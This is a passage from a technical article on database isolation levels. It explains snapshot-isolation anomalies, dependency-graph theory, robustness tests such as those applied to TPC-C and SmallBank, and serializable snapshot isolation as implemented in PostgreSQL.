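| Serializable | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The original table lists fuzzy reads as "not possible" under snapshot isolation. That is true only in the strict sense, where a transaction reads an item twice and gets different values. In the broad sense, a fuzzy read occurs whenever one transaction reads an item and another overwrites it before the first has ended. Every write skew contains that pattern, a point made in the paper's own text, so any isolation level that allows write skew must also allow fuzzy reads in the broad sense.

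Cursor stability is read committed plus a lock that the system keeps on the current row while a program reads a query result row by row. The lock prevents lost updates to rows the program reads this way, which explains the entries marked "sometimes".

Snapshot isolation is strictly stronger than read committed, but the paper is inconsistent about how it compares with locking repeatable read. The introduction places snapshot isolation between the two levels. The paper later shows that snapshot isolation and repeatable read are incomparable, meaning that each allows some nonserializable history that the other prevents.

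Moving an application between locking repeatable read and snapshot isolation can fix one bug and introduce another. In the on-call program under locking repeatable read, Alice's and Bob's transactions both hold read locks on both rows. Neither can write until the other finishes, so they deadlock, and the system has to abort one of them. Snapshot isolation lets both commit. The transaction that lists employees and then reads their count has the opposite result. Locking repeatable read allows the mismatch between ten names and a count of eleven, because row locks don't stop another transaction from inserting the new hire, while a snapshot prevents it. Neither level prevents the failure in which the two transactions each add a one-hour task to a seven-hour total and both commit.

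### What the names mean in current products

The name "repeatable read" was confusing from the start. The database author C. J. Date and IBM had used it to mean full serializability, and the standard then gave it to a level at which a repeated query can return different rows. The vendors' documentation now gives the level names these meanings:

| Product | Default | "Repeatable read" | "Serializable" |
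|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | read committed | snapshot isolation | serializable |
| Oracle | read committed | not offered | snapshot isolation |
| MySQL (InnoDB storage engine) | repeatable read | a snapshot for plain reads, the latest data for writes | serializable, through read locks |
| SQL Server | read committed | locking repeatable read | serializable, through locks on ranges |
| Aurora DSQL | snapshot isolation | equivalent to its only level | not offered |

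The standard's default is serializable, according to course slides from Postgres Pro, a PostgreSQL company. None of the five products uses that default. CockroachDB, another distributed database, uses serializable by default according to *Basic snapshot isolation*, a set of personal notes and so weaker evidence than a vendor's manual.

**PostgreSQL** accepts all four standard names but has only three distinct levels, because its read uncommitted behaves like read committed. Before version 9.1, a request for "serializable" gave snapshot isolation, which PostgreSQL now calls "repeatable read". The manual now identifies this level as snapshot isolation, a term Jepsen had once been surprised not to find in the documentation. According to the manual, attempts to enforce business rules at this level are unlikely to work without careful use of explicit locks.

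Oracle describes a serializable transaction as running as if no other user were changing the data. Alice's and Bob's transactions both ran that way, and the shift still ended up empty. The description covers what each transaction reads, but not whether the combined result matches a serial run. A serializable transaction that loses under first-updater-wins gets error ORA-08177, and the program should retry it. Oracle's serializable level also doesn't support SQL assertions, the construct for arbitrary rules that PostgreSQL's developers considered too demanding. In its error reference, Oracle recommends using read committed with assertions instead.

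**MySQL** has the most unusual version of repeatable read. According to MySQL's *Transaction Isolation Levels*, plain reads use a snapshot from the transaction's first read, but updates and locking reads use the most recent data. By those rules, the lost update from 100 to 130 can happen at the default level, since transaction 1 can read 100 from its snapshot and then overwrite a newer value. Mixing the two kinds of statement can also produce a state that, according to the MySQL 8.4 manual, "never existed in the database". Suppose accounts x and y each hold 50 in transaction 1's snapshot, and another transaction then moves 40 from x to y and commits. Transaction 1 adds 5 to y, which now holds 90, and reads both accounts again. It gets its own new value of 95 for y and the old 50 for x, a total of 145, when the accounts hold 105. The manual advises against such mixing and says programs that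 do it typically need serializable, which turns plain reads within a longer transaction into locking reads.

**Aurora DSQL** applies the first-committer-wins test when a transaction commits, according to AWS's *Concurrency control in Aurora DSQL*. The guide describes this as full ACID (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) compliance, but that label does not rule out write skew. A post on the AWS database blog equates Aurora DSQL's isolation level with PostgreSQL's repeatable read.

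In **SQL Server**, repeatable read keeps its lock-based meaning, and snapshot isolation is a separate level called SNAPSHOT, which an administrator must enable first. According to Microsoft's *SET TRANSACTION ISOLATION LEVEL*, the default level, read committed, uses short read locks on SQL Server itself, while on Azure SQL Database each statement reads from its own snapshot by default. Azure Synapse Analytics accepts the same command but defaults to read uncommitted.

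A program's isolation level can also change without any change to its code. Babelfish is an Amazon product that lets applications written for SQL Server run on a PostgreSQL database. It accepts SQL Server's level names, but AWS's *Transaction isolation levels in Babelfish* says they behave like the corresponding PostgreSQL levels. In the on-call program, repeatable read on SQL Server uses read locks that stop Alice and Bob from both leaving. On Babelfish, the same setting gives snapshot isolation, so both can leave.

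## The dependency patterns behind every snapshot anomaly

The on-call roster, the job tasks and the swapped copies share a pattern in the graph of which transaction must come before which. Atul Adya's 1999 MIT thesis introduced such graphs for databases that keep several versions of each item. Later work used them to show that the pattern occurs in every non-serializable history under snapshot isolation, and to check programs for it before they run.

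### Three kinds of edge

The graph has a node for each committed transaction. An edge from A to B means that A must come before B in any equivalent serial order. Three situations create an edge:

- Write-read (wr): A wrote a version of an item, and B read that version.
- Write-write (ww): A wrote a version of an item, and B wrote the next version.
- Read-write (rw), or anti-dependency: A read a version of an item, and B wrote the next version.

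Under snapshot isolation, the versions of an item follow the order in which their writers committed.

An anti-dependency edge runs from the reader to the writer, because the reader got the old value and so must come first, even if the write happened earlier by the clock. If transaction 2 writes x privately and transaction 1 then reads x from its snapshot, transaction 1 still gets the old version, so the edge runs from 1 to 2.

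Search conditions also create edges. If A's snapshot does not include B's commit, and B's write changes the set of rows that match A's query, there is an anti-dependency from A to B. In the job-task example, each transaction inserts a row that the other's query would have matched, so anti-dependencies run in both directions. Fekete and colleagues count only writes that change the set of matching rows, since other writes cannot affect the query.

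If the graph has no cycle, the history is serializable. We can order the transactions so that every edge points forward, then run them serially in that order. If T originally read the version of x written by S, the wr edge puts S before T. The rw edge puts the writer of the next version after T, and ww edges put all later writers after that one and all earlier writers before S. So S is the last transaction to write x before T runs, and T reads the same version as in the original history. Every transaction therefore reads and writes the same values as it did originally, and the database ends in the same state.

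The converse also holds. In Cerone and Gotsman's version of the theorem, a history is serializable if and only if it has an acyclic dependency graph.

In the on-call case, x is Alice's row and y is Bob's. Alice's transaction read y before Bob's changed it, and Bob's read x before Alice's changed it:

    Alice's transaction --rw on y--> Bob's transaction
    Bob's transaction   --rw on x--> Alice's transaction

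Each transaction must come before the other, so no serial order exists.

### How the edges relate to time

Snapshot isolation limits when the two ends of an edge can run:

| Edge from A to B | When A and B can run |
|---|---|
| wr | A commits before B starts |
| ww | A commits before B starts |
| rw | A commits before B starts, or A and B are concurrent |

For a wr edge from A to B, B's snapshot must include A's commit. For a ww edge, the two transactions cannot have overlapped, because first-committer-wins would have aborted one of them. An anti-dependency allows them to overlap, but B cannot have committed before A started, because A's snapshot would then have included B's version.

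The table implies that for any edge from A to B, A starts before B commits, and that if A and B are concurrent, the edge must be an anti-dependency.

Anti-dependencies can also occur between transactions that are not concurrent, so Ports and Grittner simplify slightly when they describe them as occurring between concurrent transactions. If one transaction reads x and commits, and another starts an hour later and overwrites x, there is an anti-dependency between them. It runs from the earlier transaction to the later one and does no harm by itself.

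### Two anti-dependencies in a row

Adya had observed that every cycle under snapshot isolation contains at least two anti-dependencies. Fekete and colleagues proved that two of them must be adjacent. If a history produced under snapshot isolation is not serializable, its graph has a cycle, and every cycle contains three consecutive transactions

    A --rw--> B --rw--> C

where A and B are concurrent, and so are B and C. The transaction in the middle, B, is the pivot. A and C can be the same transaction, as they are in write skew.

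The proof needs only the two facts about timing. Take any cycle, and let C be the transaction in it that commits first. Let B be the transaction just before C in the cycle, and A the one just before B.

1. The edge from B to C means that B started before C committed. B committed after C, because C was the first in the cycle to commit. So C committed while B was still running. The two are concurrent, and the edge between them is an anti-dependency.
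2. The edge from A to B means that A started before B committed. Suppose A had also committed before B started. Since B started before C committed, A would then have committed before C, which is impossible. So A and B are concurrent too, and the edge between them is an anti-dependency. (If A and C are the same transaction, step 1 already gives the overlap.)

The proof also shows that C, the transaction at the end of the second anti-dependency, commits before every other transaction in the cycle. In the roster example, Alice's transaction commits first, so it takes the place of C, and Bob's is the pivot. If a history has two consecutive anti-dependencies but the third transaction commits last, those three transactions do not form the pattern from the proof. Commit order matters to systems that look for pivots while transactions run, as serializable snapshot isolation does, because two anti-dependencies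 in a row are often harmless. If no path leads from C back to A, the serial order A, B, C may be valid.

A cycle can pass through other transactions on the way from C back to A. Fekete and colleagues show that if this part of the cycle has only wr and ww edges, all the transactions in between start and finish while the pivot is running. They start after C commits, which is after the pivot started, and they finish before A starts, which is before the pivot commits. The longer a transaction runs, the more time there is for such a cycle to form with it as the pivot.

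The two anti-dependencies must also concern different items, a condition Cerone and Gotsman add to their version of the theorem. If both concerned x, B and C would both have written x while running concurrently, and first-committer-wins would have aborted one of them.

Cerone and Gotsman also prove the converse, which they describe as harder. If every cycle in a dependency graph contains two adjacent anti-dependencies, some run under snapshot isolation produces that graph. The pattern therefore describes exactly what snapshot isolation allows, and one can use it without knowing when any transaction started or committed.

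This makes it easy to check other anomalies. In the lost update from the previous section, transaction 1 overwrites transaction 2's deposit without having read it, which creates a ww edge from 2 to 1 and an anti-dependency from 1 to 2. The cycle has only one anti-dependency, so snapshot isolation cannot produce it.

A "long fork" has two, but they are not adjacent. Transactions 1 and 2 write posts x and y. Transaction 3 reads the new x and the old y, while transaction 4 reads the old x and the new y:

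    T1 --wr on x--> T3 --rw on y--> T2 --wr on y--> T4 --rw on x--> T1

The two readers see the posts in different orders. Snapshot isolation rules this out, because all snapshots must reflect the same order of commits. Parallel snapshot isolation, a weaker level designed for large distributed databases, allows it.

### A report that closes the cycle

*A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004) used an example with one customer and two accounts to show that a read-only transaction can return an incorrect result even when the updates are serializable. For almost a decade after snapshot isolation was defined in 1995, researchers had assumed that read-only transactions were always safe at this level, because they read all their data as of one instant, including every committed change and no unfinished ones.

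The checking account x and the savings account y both start at 0. Transaction 1 deposits 20 in savings. Transaction 2 withdraws 10 from checking, and takes a further 1 as a charge if the withdrawal makes the combined balance negative. Transaction 3 prints both balances. The history is

    r2[x=0] r2[y=0] r1[y=0] w1[y=20] c1 r3[x=0] r3[y=20] c3 w2[x=-11] c2

The withdrawal starts before the deposit commits, so it reads two empty accounts. It computes a combined balance of −10, deducts the charge and writes −11. Its write set is {x} and the deposit's is {y}, so both commit. The report starts after the deposit commits and finishes before the withdrawal does, so it prints 0 for checking and 20 for savings.

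There are six ways to run the three transactions serially:

| Serial order | Report prints (checking, savings) | Final checking balance |
|---|---|---|
| deposit, withdrawal, report | −10, 20 | −10 |
| deposit, report, withdrawal | 0, 20 | −10 |
| withdrawal, deposit, report | −11, 20 | −11 |
| withdrawal, report, deposit | −11, 0 | −11 |
| report, deposit, withdrawal | 0, 0 | −10 |
| report, withdrawal, deposit | 0, 0 | −11 |

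Only one order prints 0 and 20, and in that order the customer pays no charge. The history is not serializable.

Without the report, the final balances of −11 and 20 match a serial run in which the withdrawal goes first. The graph has a single edge, an anti-dependency from the withdrawal to the deposit, because the withdrawal read the savings balance that the deposit replaced. No edge runs the other way, because the deposit neither reads nor writes the checking account. Fekete and colleagues note that without the report, these two transactions are always serializable, whatever the amounts.

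The report adds two edges. It read the deposit's new savings balance, so it must come after the deposit. It read the old checking balance, so it must come before the withdrawal:

    deposit --wr on y--> report --rw on x--> withdrawal --rw on y--> deposit

The withdrawal is the pivot. The deposit is at the end of the second anti-dependency and commits first, as the refinement requires.

The anomaly differs from write skew, although Brooker, who found it "spooky" when he first read about it, now describes it as a fairly straightforward constraint violation caused by write skew. Both anomalies have a pivot, but in write skew each of two transactions reads something that the other overwrites, and here the deposit never reads the checking account. The stored data also satisfies every invariant that the two updates preserve, because it matches a serial run of them. But the printout can mislead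 the customer, who could see 20 in savings, conclude that the withdrawal was covered, and then find that the bank had charged for it anyway.

Ports and Grittner give an example with more at stake. A shop tags each receipt with the current batch number. One program adds a receipt, another closes the batch by raising the number, and a third reports the total for the batch just closed. Once the report has shown a total, that total should never change. Suppose a receipt transaction reads the old batch number, another transaction closes the batch and commits, and the report runs before the receipt commits. When the receipt does commit, it changes the total that the report has already shown. The receipt transaction is again the pivot, and the history would be serializable if nobody had run the report.

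In a comment on *A read-only transaction anomaly under snapshot isolation*, a blog post that works through the 2004 paper, Tobin Baker faults serializability itself because it doesn't take commit order into account. The bank example supports his point, since the only serial order that fits the two updates puts the withdrawal first, although the deposit committed first. If the serial order had to follow the commit order, the charge would be an error whether or not a report ran. But that requirement is stronger than serializability, and the usual proof that correct transactions preserve an invariant does not need it.

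### Testing programs before they run

A developer usually wants to know from an application's programs alone whether any run can go wrong. For this, Fekete and colleagues use a static dependency graph, which has a node for each program instead of each transaction. There is an edge from program P to program Q if snapshot isolation allows some history in which a run of P has an edge to a run of Q. The edge is vulnerable if the two runs can be concurrent, which is possible only for an anti-dependency.

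An anti-dependency between P and Q is not vulnerable if they also write a common item every time it occurs, because first-committer-wins then prevents overlapping runs from both committing.

A dangerous structure consists of a vulnerable edge from R to P, a vulnerable edge from P to Q, and some path from Q back to R. R, P and Q need not be different programs. Two runs of the on-call program can each read the row that the other changes, so the program has a vulnerable edge to itself. This loop is a dangerous structure in which the same program is R, P and Q.

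If the static graph has no dangerous structure, every history the application can produce under snapshot isolation is serializable. The proof starts from the fact that a non-serializable history has a cycle with two consecutive anti-dependencies between concurrent transactions. Replacing each transaction in the cycle with the program it came from turns those anti-dependencies into two consecutive vulnerable edges, and the rest of the cycle into the path back. Together, these form a dangerous structure in the static graph.

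An even simpler check is to look for programs with both an incoming and an outgoing vulnerable edge, without searching for cycles. If there are none, no run of any program can be a pivot, and the application is safe.

An application with no dangerous structure is safe, but finding one does not prove that the application is unsafe, because its edges may never occur together in a real run.

**TPC-C.** Fekete and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark from 1992 that models a wholesale business. It has nine tables and five programs, which place orders, take payments, deliver orders, look up a customer's last order and check stock levels. No theory was available when two official auditors had to certify that TPC-C ran serializably under Oracle's form of snapshot isolation, so they did it by "thinking hard about it".

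The analysis lists which programs read and which write each column of the tables. When one program reads a field that another writes, there is an anti-dependency from the reader to the writer. It is vulnerable unless the reader always writes that field too. For example, the stock-level program reads a sales district's next order number, which the new-order program increments, so the anti-dependency from stock-level to new-order is vulnerable. Payment and delivery both read the customer's balance, but both also update it, so the anti-dependencies between them are not vulnerable.

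At first the graph has a dangerous structure. The order-status program has a vulnerable edge to delivery, because it reads order details that delivery changes. Delivery has a vulnerable edge to new-order, because it searches for the oldest undelivered order and a new order could change the result. New-order has an edge back to order-status, which can read the order just placed.

But a single run of delivery never has both vulnerable edges. If it finds an order to deliver, a concurrent new order cannot affect the search, since new orders get higher numbers and delivery takes the lowest. If it finds no order, a concurrent new order could have changed the result, but delivery then writes nothing that order-status could have read. Fekete and colleagues therefore split delivery into two programs, one for each case. After the split, no program has both an incoming and an outgoing vulnerable edge,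 so TPC-C is serializable under snapshot isolation.

The items in this analysis are single fields, but the result also holds for databases that check for write conflicts on whole rows, because a row-level check rejects every history that a field-level check would reject.

Fekete and colleagues did the analysis by hand and doubted that software could do all of it. For example, an expert might have to point out that opening a new bank account cannot affect a search for overdrawn accounts, because a new account is never overdrawn. Programs with loops or conditional writes need extra bookkeeping in the analysis.

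**SmallBank** is a smaller benchmark, and it fails the test. Each customer has a savings account and a checking account, and there are five programs:

| Program | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | savings and checking | nothing |
| DepositChecking | checking | checking |
| TransactSavings | savings | savings |
| Amalgamate | one customer's two accounts, another's checking | the same three accounts |
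| WriteCheck | savings and checking | checking |

Three of the programs write everything they read, so they have no vulnerable edges going out. Balance writes nothing, so it has a vulnerable edge to each of the others but none coming in. That leaves WriteCheck. It reads the savings account without writing it, and TransactSavings can change that account at the same time. (Amalgamate changes savings too, but it also writes the same customer's checking account, so it cannot overlap with WriteCheck and commit.) The dangerous structure is

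    Balance --vulnerable rw--> WriteCheck --vulnerable rw--> TransactSavings --wr--> Balance

WriteCheck deducts an extra 1 when the two accounts together do not cover the check. The programs therefore have the same structure as the read-only anomaly, with Balance as the report, WriteCheck as the withdrawal and TransactSavings as the deposit. The history with the final balance of −11 is an actual run of these programs, which settles the question the static test leaves open.

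It is not safe either to reduce overhead by running Balance at read committed while the other four programs stay at snapshot isolation, even though Balance only reads. *Using Read Promotion and Mixed Isolation Levels for Performant Yet Serializable Execution* (2025) gives three transactions that show this. The bank history is also a counterexample, since the report reads the latest committed balances and would get the same values at read committed.

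### Deciding robustness exactly

A set of programs is robust against an isolation level if every history it can produce at that level is serializable. The dangerous-structure test can prove robustness but not disprove it. Later researchers looked for exact answers, and how hard these are to compute depends heavily on how the programs are described.

The easiest case is a fixed set of transactions, each with a known list of reads and writes. According to *Robustness against Read Committed for Transaction Templates with Functional Constraints* (2022), Fekete's separate, solo 2005 paper gave the first exact condition for such a set to be robust against snapshot isolation. His condition also covers sets in which some transactions use locks and others use snapshots. For the general problem, in which each transaction has its own isolation level, the 2025 paper cites a polynomial-time algorithm.

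Cerone and Gotsman's exact result concerns a single dependency graph. The graph belongs to a non-serializable history under snapshot isolation exactly when it has a cycle and every cycle contains the two adjacent anti-dependencies. To analyse programs, they use the sets of items that each program may read or write. These sets cover every possible run but can include combinations that never occur, so their test for programs, like the 2005 test, can raise false alarms. They also give a test for whether an application behaves the same under parallel snapshot isolation as under ordinary snapshot isolation, which amounts to ruling out cycles like the long fork.

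An exact answer for general programs takes far more computation. *Checking Robustness Against Snapshot Isolation* (2019) translates the problem into a standard one in program verification, whether a concurrent program can reach a given state when its steps interleave. The translation takes polynomial time, but the verification problem is hard. For programs with finitely many states, deciding robustness is PSPACE-complete if the number of sites is fixed, so memory polynomial in the input size is enough, but no polynomial-time method is known. If the number of sites is not fixed, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory needed can grow exponentially. The paper also describes a proof method that takes less computation, which shows that certain steps can be reordered without changing the result. If enough of them can, the extra behaviors that snapshot isolation allows are harmless.

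*Robustness against Read Committed for Transaction Templates* (Vandevoort, Ketsman, Koch and Neven, 2021) analyzes transaction templates, which are functions with parameters, such as a stored procedure that takes a customer number. The analysis covers every way of filling in the parameters. It tests whether applications are safe under read committed, in the form where each read gets the latest committed version. At that level, a dependency cycle needs only one edge that runs against the order of commits, so more applications fail than under snapshot isolation. Those that pass can run at a level with less overhead and still be serializable.

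They obtained an exact polynomial-time test. The 2022 paper lowered the complexity to NLOGSPACE, a class within polynomial time whose typical problem is finding a path through a graph. Both bounds apply to templates without functional constraints (declared links between rows, such as the rule that an order belongs to one customer). These results do not apply to snapshot isolation, where a test must rule out a different kind of cycle.

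The 2025 paper extends the template approach to applications that mix isolation levels. Its definition requires the templates to be safe for every possible database and every choice of parameters. The SmallBank counterexample fails this requirement with only one run each of three programs.

All these methods need the full list of programs in advance. Ports and Grittner object that even an application built entirely from stored procedures usually gets occasional unplanned queries, as when an administrator repairs a damaged record by hand. Even queries that only read must be on the list. If an administrator backs up the database between the deposit and the withdrawal, the backup contains the same impossible pair of balances as the customer's printout.

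## Mechanisms that restore serializability

A system that enforces serializability while transactions run can handle any transaction that arrives, including an administrator's unplanned backup, without a list of programs in advance. It does this by making some transactions wait or restart. Where a database offers only snapshot isolation, developers can instead change the programs so that the first-committer-wins rule catches conflicts it would otherwise miss.

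### Two-phase locking

Under strict two-phase locking, a transaction takes a read lock on each item before reading it and a write lock before writing it, and it keeps all its locks until it commits or aborts. Several transactions can hold read locks on an item at once, but if one holds a write lock, no other transaction can hold any lock on that item.

Holding locks until commit ensures serializability. Suppose transactions A and B conflict on an item and A accesses it first. A's lock blocks B until A commits, so A commits before B. Every edge in the dependency graph therefore runs from an earlier commit to a later one, so the graph has no cycles and the commit order is a valid serial order.

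In the on-call example, x is Alice's row and y is Bob's:

| Time | Transaction 1 (Alice) | Transaction 2 (Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes read locks on x and y; counts 2 | |
| 2 | | takes read locks on x and y; counts 2 |
| 3 | requests a write lock on x; waits for transaction 2 | |
| 4 | | requests a write lock on y; waits for transaction 1 |
| 5 | | the system finds the deadlock and aborts transaction 2 |
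| 6 | gets the lock, sets x to "reserve" and commits | |
| 7 | | starts again, counts 1 and aborts |

The system causes the abort at time 5, and the program's own rule causes the one at time 7. Cahill and colleagues' version of the program also deadlocks, because it changes the doctor's status before counting, so each transaction needs to read a row that the other has locked for writing. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, blocking and deadlocks can severely reduce throughput and slow response times when many transactions compete for the same data.

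Row locks alone do not protect the eight-hour cap on job tasks, because a transaction can't lock a row that doesn't exist yet. Eswaran and colleagues proposed the predicate lock, which covers a search condition and stops other transactions from inserting, changing or deleting any row that would affect the result. Most systems approximate it with index-range locks. A query locks the part of the index it scanned, including the gaps between entries, and an insert into one of those gaps has to wait. In the job-task example, both transactions lock the same range, both inserts wait, and the system breaks the deadlock by aborting one transaction.

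A range lock can also block harmless changes. If the on-call query locks the range for Monday night, a third doctor who wants to join the shift has to wait, even though adding a doctor could not break the rule.

### Optimistic validation

Optimistic validation lets transactions run without locks. Each transaction keeps its writes private and keeps a list of what it read. When it tries to commit, the system checks whether any transaction that committed in the meantime has overwritten an item on that list. If so, the transaction trying to commit aborts and starts again.

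Alice's transaction passes because no other transaction has committed since it started. Bob's transaction aborts because it has read x and y, and Alice's commit has replaced x.

The proof for serial runs failed under snapshot isolation because the state D that Bob read from differed from the state D′ in which his change took effect. Validation guarantees that D and D′ agree on everything the transaction read, so a condition it checked in D still holds in D′. For the job tasks, the record of reads must include the search condition, and a new row that matches the condition must count as an overwrite.

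In the lecture slides *Snapshot Isolation Concurrency Control*, Röhm (2013) recommends optimistic methods when conflicts are rare, because they avoid the work of managing locks and finding deadlocks. When conflicts are common, validation throws away a lot of finished work, some of it unnecessarily. In the bank example, the withdrawal and the deposit are serializable by themselves, but validation aborts the withdrawal because the deposit replaced a balance that the withdrawal had read. Two-phase locking would make the deposit wait. Ports and Grittner observe that both methods essentially forbid every anti-dependency between concurrent transactions, although a single anti-dependency does no harm by itself.

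### Serializable snapshot isolation

Serializable snapshot isolation (SSI), which Cahill and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows single anti-dependencies. It runs transactions under ordinary snapshot isolation and aborts one transaction whenever a pivot appears. This prevents all non-serializable histories, because every such history under snapshot isolation contains a pivot.

Each transaction has two flags. The "in" flag means that a concurrent transaction has an anti-dependency to this transaction, and the "out" flag means that this transaction has an anti-dependency to a concurrent one. A transaction with both flags set is a pivot.

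The system has to detect an anti-dependency whether the read or the write comes first. If the write came first, the system detects that the reader's snapshot holds an outdated version of the item, and it sets the reader's "out" flag and the writer's "in" flag. If the read came first, the system needs a record of it, so SSI uses a lock called SIREAD, which marks the item as read by a transaction but doesn't block other transactions. When a later write encounters this lock, the system sets the same two flags.

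The on-call example then runs as follows:

1. Both transactions count two doctors and leave SIREAD locks on x and y.
2. Alice's transaction writes x and finds Bob's SIREAD lock. The system sets "in" for Alice's transaction and "out" for Bob's.
3. Bob's transaction writes y and finds Alice's SIREAD lock. Its "in" flag is now set too, so it is a pivot and the system aborts it.
4. Alice's transaction commits.

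Alice's transaction is also a pivot in this history. Aborting either pivot breaks the cycle, and Cahill and colleagues' prototype aborts whichever it detects first.

The system must keep a transaction's SIREAD locks and flags after the transaction commits, until every transaction that overlapped with it has ended. Suppose Alice's transaction overwrites a row that Bob's has read, which sets the "in" flag on Alice's, and then commits before Bob's writes anything. When Bob's transaction writes y, which Alice's had read, the system needs Alice's SIREAD lock on y to detect the second anti-dependency. Alice's transaction can no longer abort, so the system aborts Bob's.

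Cahill and colleagues built SSI into Berkeley DB, an embedded database, by changing 692 of its more than 200,000 lines of code. They tested it by running every interleaving of small sets of transactions known to cause write skew. Whenever the transactions overlapped, one of them aborted, while plain snapshot isolation let every interleaving commit.

The price is that SSI also aborts some harmless histories. The flags don't record whether a path leads from the end of the pattern back to its start, which is what completes a cycle. In the bank example, transaction 1 is the deposit into savings (y), transaction 2 the withdrawal from checking (x) and transaction 3 the report. Let the report finish before the deposit starts:

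    r2[x=0] r2[y=0] r3[x=0] r3[y=0] c3 r1[y=0] w1[y=20] c1 w2[x=-11] c2

The result is the same as running the report, the withdrawal and the deposit in that order. But the withdrawal has an incoming anti-dependency from the report and an outgoing one to the deposit, so SSI aborts it. Cahill and colleagues accepted such false positives because testing the whole graph for cycles at each operation would take a lot of computation.

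### The PostgreSQL version

PostgreSQL 9.1 was the first production release of a database to include SSI. For each transaction, it keeps a list of anti-dependencies instead of two flags, so it can check which transactions were involved and when they committed. This allows two refinements that reduce false positives.

**Commit order.** In any real anomaly, the transaction at the end of the second anti-dependency commits before all the others in the cycle. In the history above, that transaction is the deposit. The report committed before it, so PostgreSQL can let all three transactions commit.

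**Read-only transactions.** Now suppose that the report starts before the deposit commits and finishes afterward:

    r2[x=0] r2[y=0] r3[x=0] r1[y=0] w1[y=20] c1 r3[y=0] c3 w2[x=-11] c2

The deposit commits first this time, so the commit-order rule doesn't help. The history is still harmless, because the report's snapshot is older than the deposit and the report prints two empty accounts, as if it had run first. Ports and Grittner proved that a read-only transaction at the start of the pattern can belong to an anomaly only if the transaction at the end committed before the read-only one took its snapshot. An anomaly requires a cycle, so some transaction must come just before the read-only one. The read-only transaction writes nothing, so it must have read something the preceding transaction wrote, and that transaction must have committed before the snapshot. The transaction at the end of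 the pattern is the first in the cycle to commit, so it also committed before the snapshot.

Some false positives remain. If the report starts after the deposit commits but prints only the checking account, no dependency connects the deposit to the report, and the transactions can be ordered validly as report, withdrawal, deposit. PostgreSQL still aborts one of them. A variant called precisely serializable snapshot isolation (PSSI) avoids this by keeping all three kinds of edge and testing for cycles. On a benchmark designed to provoke false aborts, it cut the abort rate by up to 40%. Ports and Grittner decided against PSSI because it needs more memory and because well under 1% of transactions failed in the workloads they tested.

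They also had a less obvious reason, which was that a false positive by the database's records can protect a user who combines the results of two transactions. Suppose the customer sees the 20 in savings in one transaction, then looks at the checking account in another. The customer knows the deposit came before the second report, but the database has no edge between them. An exact cycle test would let the withdrawal commit with its charge, but SSI's cruder test aborts it.

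PostgreSQL also chooses which transaction to abort more carefully than the 2008 prototype. When the prototype aborts Bob's transaction, Alice's may still be running, so an immediate retry can overlap with it and fail in the same way. PostgreSQL aborts nothing until the transaction at the end of the pattern has committed, and then aborts the pivot if it can. Alice's transaction commits, Bob's fails when it tries to commit, and the retry starts from a snapshot in which Alice is already on reserve. The PostgreSQL Wiki shows the same sequence for a customer who tries to withdraw $900 from each of two accounts that each hold $500. The second withdrawal fails with a serialization error, and when the application retries, it finds a combined balance of $100 and refuses the second withdrawal.

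A long backup is a problem for SSI because it reads a lot of data and the system must keep other transactions' SIREAD locks until the backup ends. PostgreSQL lets an administrator mark such a transaction as deferrable. The transaction then waits for a "safe snapshot", one that no concurrent transaction can make part of an anomaly, before running without tracking or the risk of an abort. Ports and Grittner tested this 1,200 times under a heavy benchmark load. The median wait was 1.98 seconds, 90% of waits were under 6 seconds, and none exceeded 20 seconds. In theory, however, a safe snapshot might never arrive.

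SSI also complicates replication. With locking or optimistic validation, commit order is a valid serial order, so a replica that applies changes in that order always shows a state from some serial run. With SSI, a replica could show the deposit while the withdrawal is still running, and a report on the replica would leave no SIREAD locks on the main server. PostgreSQL therefore did not allow serializable transactions on replicas in 2012, and its developers planned to use safe snapshots there.

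*Efficiently making (almost) any concurrency control mechanism serializable* (2016) describes a "serial safety net", a serializability check that can be added to an existing scheme such as snapshot isolation or read committed. The existing scheme still schedules the transactions, while the safety net tracks the dependencies between them and tests each one at commit.

### Repairs inside the application

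Developers can also keep snapshot isolation and create a write conflict where one is needed to break the dangerous pattern. Fekete and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

The first is to materialize the conflict in a row that every transaction involved must update. For the hospital, this could be a table with one row per shift that holds the number of doctors on call. Alice's transaction now writes x and Monday night's row, and Bob's writes y and the same row. First-committer-wins detects the overlap and aborts whichever transaction tries to commit second. The shared row's value can be meaningless, as long as every transaction writes to it. The method also works when the conflict involves rows that don't exist yet, so a row for each set of job tasks would protect the eight-hour cap. A single row for the whole hospital would cause needless conflicts, such as between a doctor leaving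 on Monday and another leaving on Tuesday.

The second way is promotion, which turns a read into a write. Each on-call transaction could write back the unchanged status of every doctor it counted. Both write sets then contain x and y, so only one transaction can commit. Promotion can't protect the job tasks, because two transactions that insert different rows have no common row to promote.

Many databases offer SELECT FOR UPDATE, a query that locks the rows it returns, as a cheaper way to promote a read. Its effect depends on the product. Suppose that both on-call transactions count with it, and Bob's has to wait until Alice's commits:

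- On Oracle, Fekete and colleagues report, the clause gives the impression of a write. Bob's transaction aborts under first-updater-wins and must retry.
- PostgreSQL at its snapshot level also returns an error to Bob, because Alice's transaction really did change x.
- In MySQL's InnoDB engine, Röhm notes, a locking read returns the latest committed value and there is no first-committer-wins rule. Bob's query therefore counts one doctor, and his program stops without a retry.

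All three keep a doctor on the shift, but they differ when a transaction locks a row without changing it. Suppose the report that prints 0 and 20 between the deposit and the withdrawal reads the checking account with SELECT FOR UPDATE. If the database treats the lock as a write, the withdrawal later aborts. PostgreSQL releases the lock when the report commits and creates no new version of the row, so the withdrawal can still write −11 and the anomaly remains. To prevent this, the program has to update the row, even if it sets the balance to its existing value.

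Breaking either of the two anti-dependencies is enough, so developers also have to choose which conflict to create. In SmallBank, they could promote WriteCheck's read of the savings account or Balance's read of the checking account. The second choice turns Balance, the only read-only program, into a writer that can conflict with every program that changes the same account. *Using Read Promotion and Mixed Isolation Levels for Performant Yet Serializable Execution* proposes a systematic search for such code changes, keeping those that preserve the program's meaning and allow a better choice of isolation levels.

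In *Ensuring Serializable Executions with Snapshot Isolation DBMS*, Alomari (2009) made the transactions that need to conflict do so outside the data, by locking an object in a separate lock manager. In his experiments, peak performance stayed similar to that of plain snapshot isolation whichever transactions he modified, whereas some choices of ordinary code changes reduced performance substantially.

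### Measured costs

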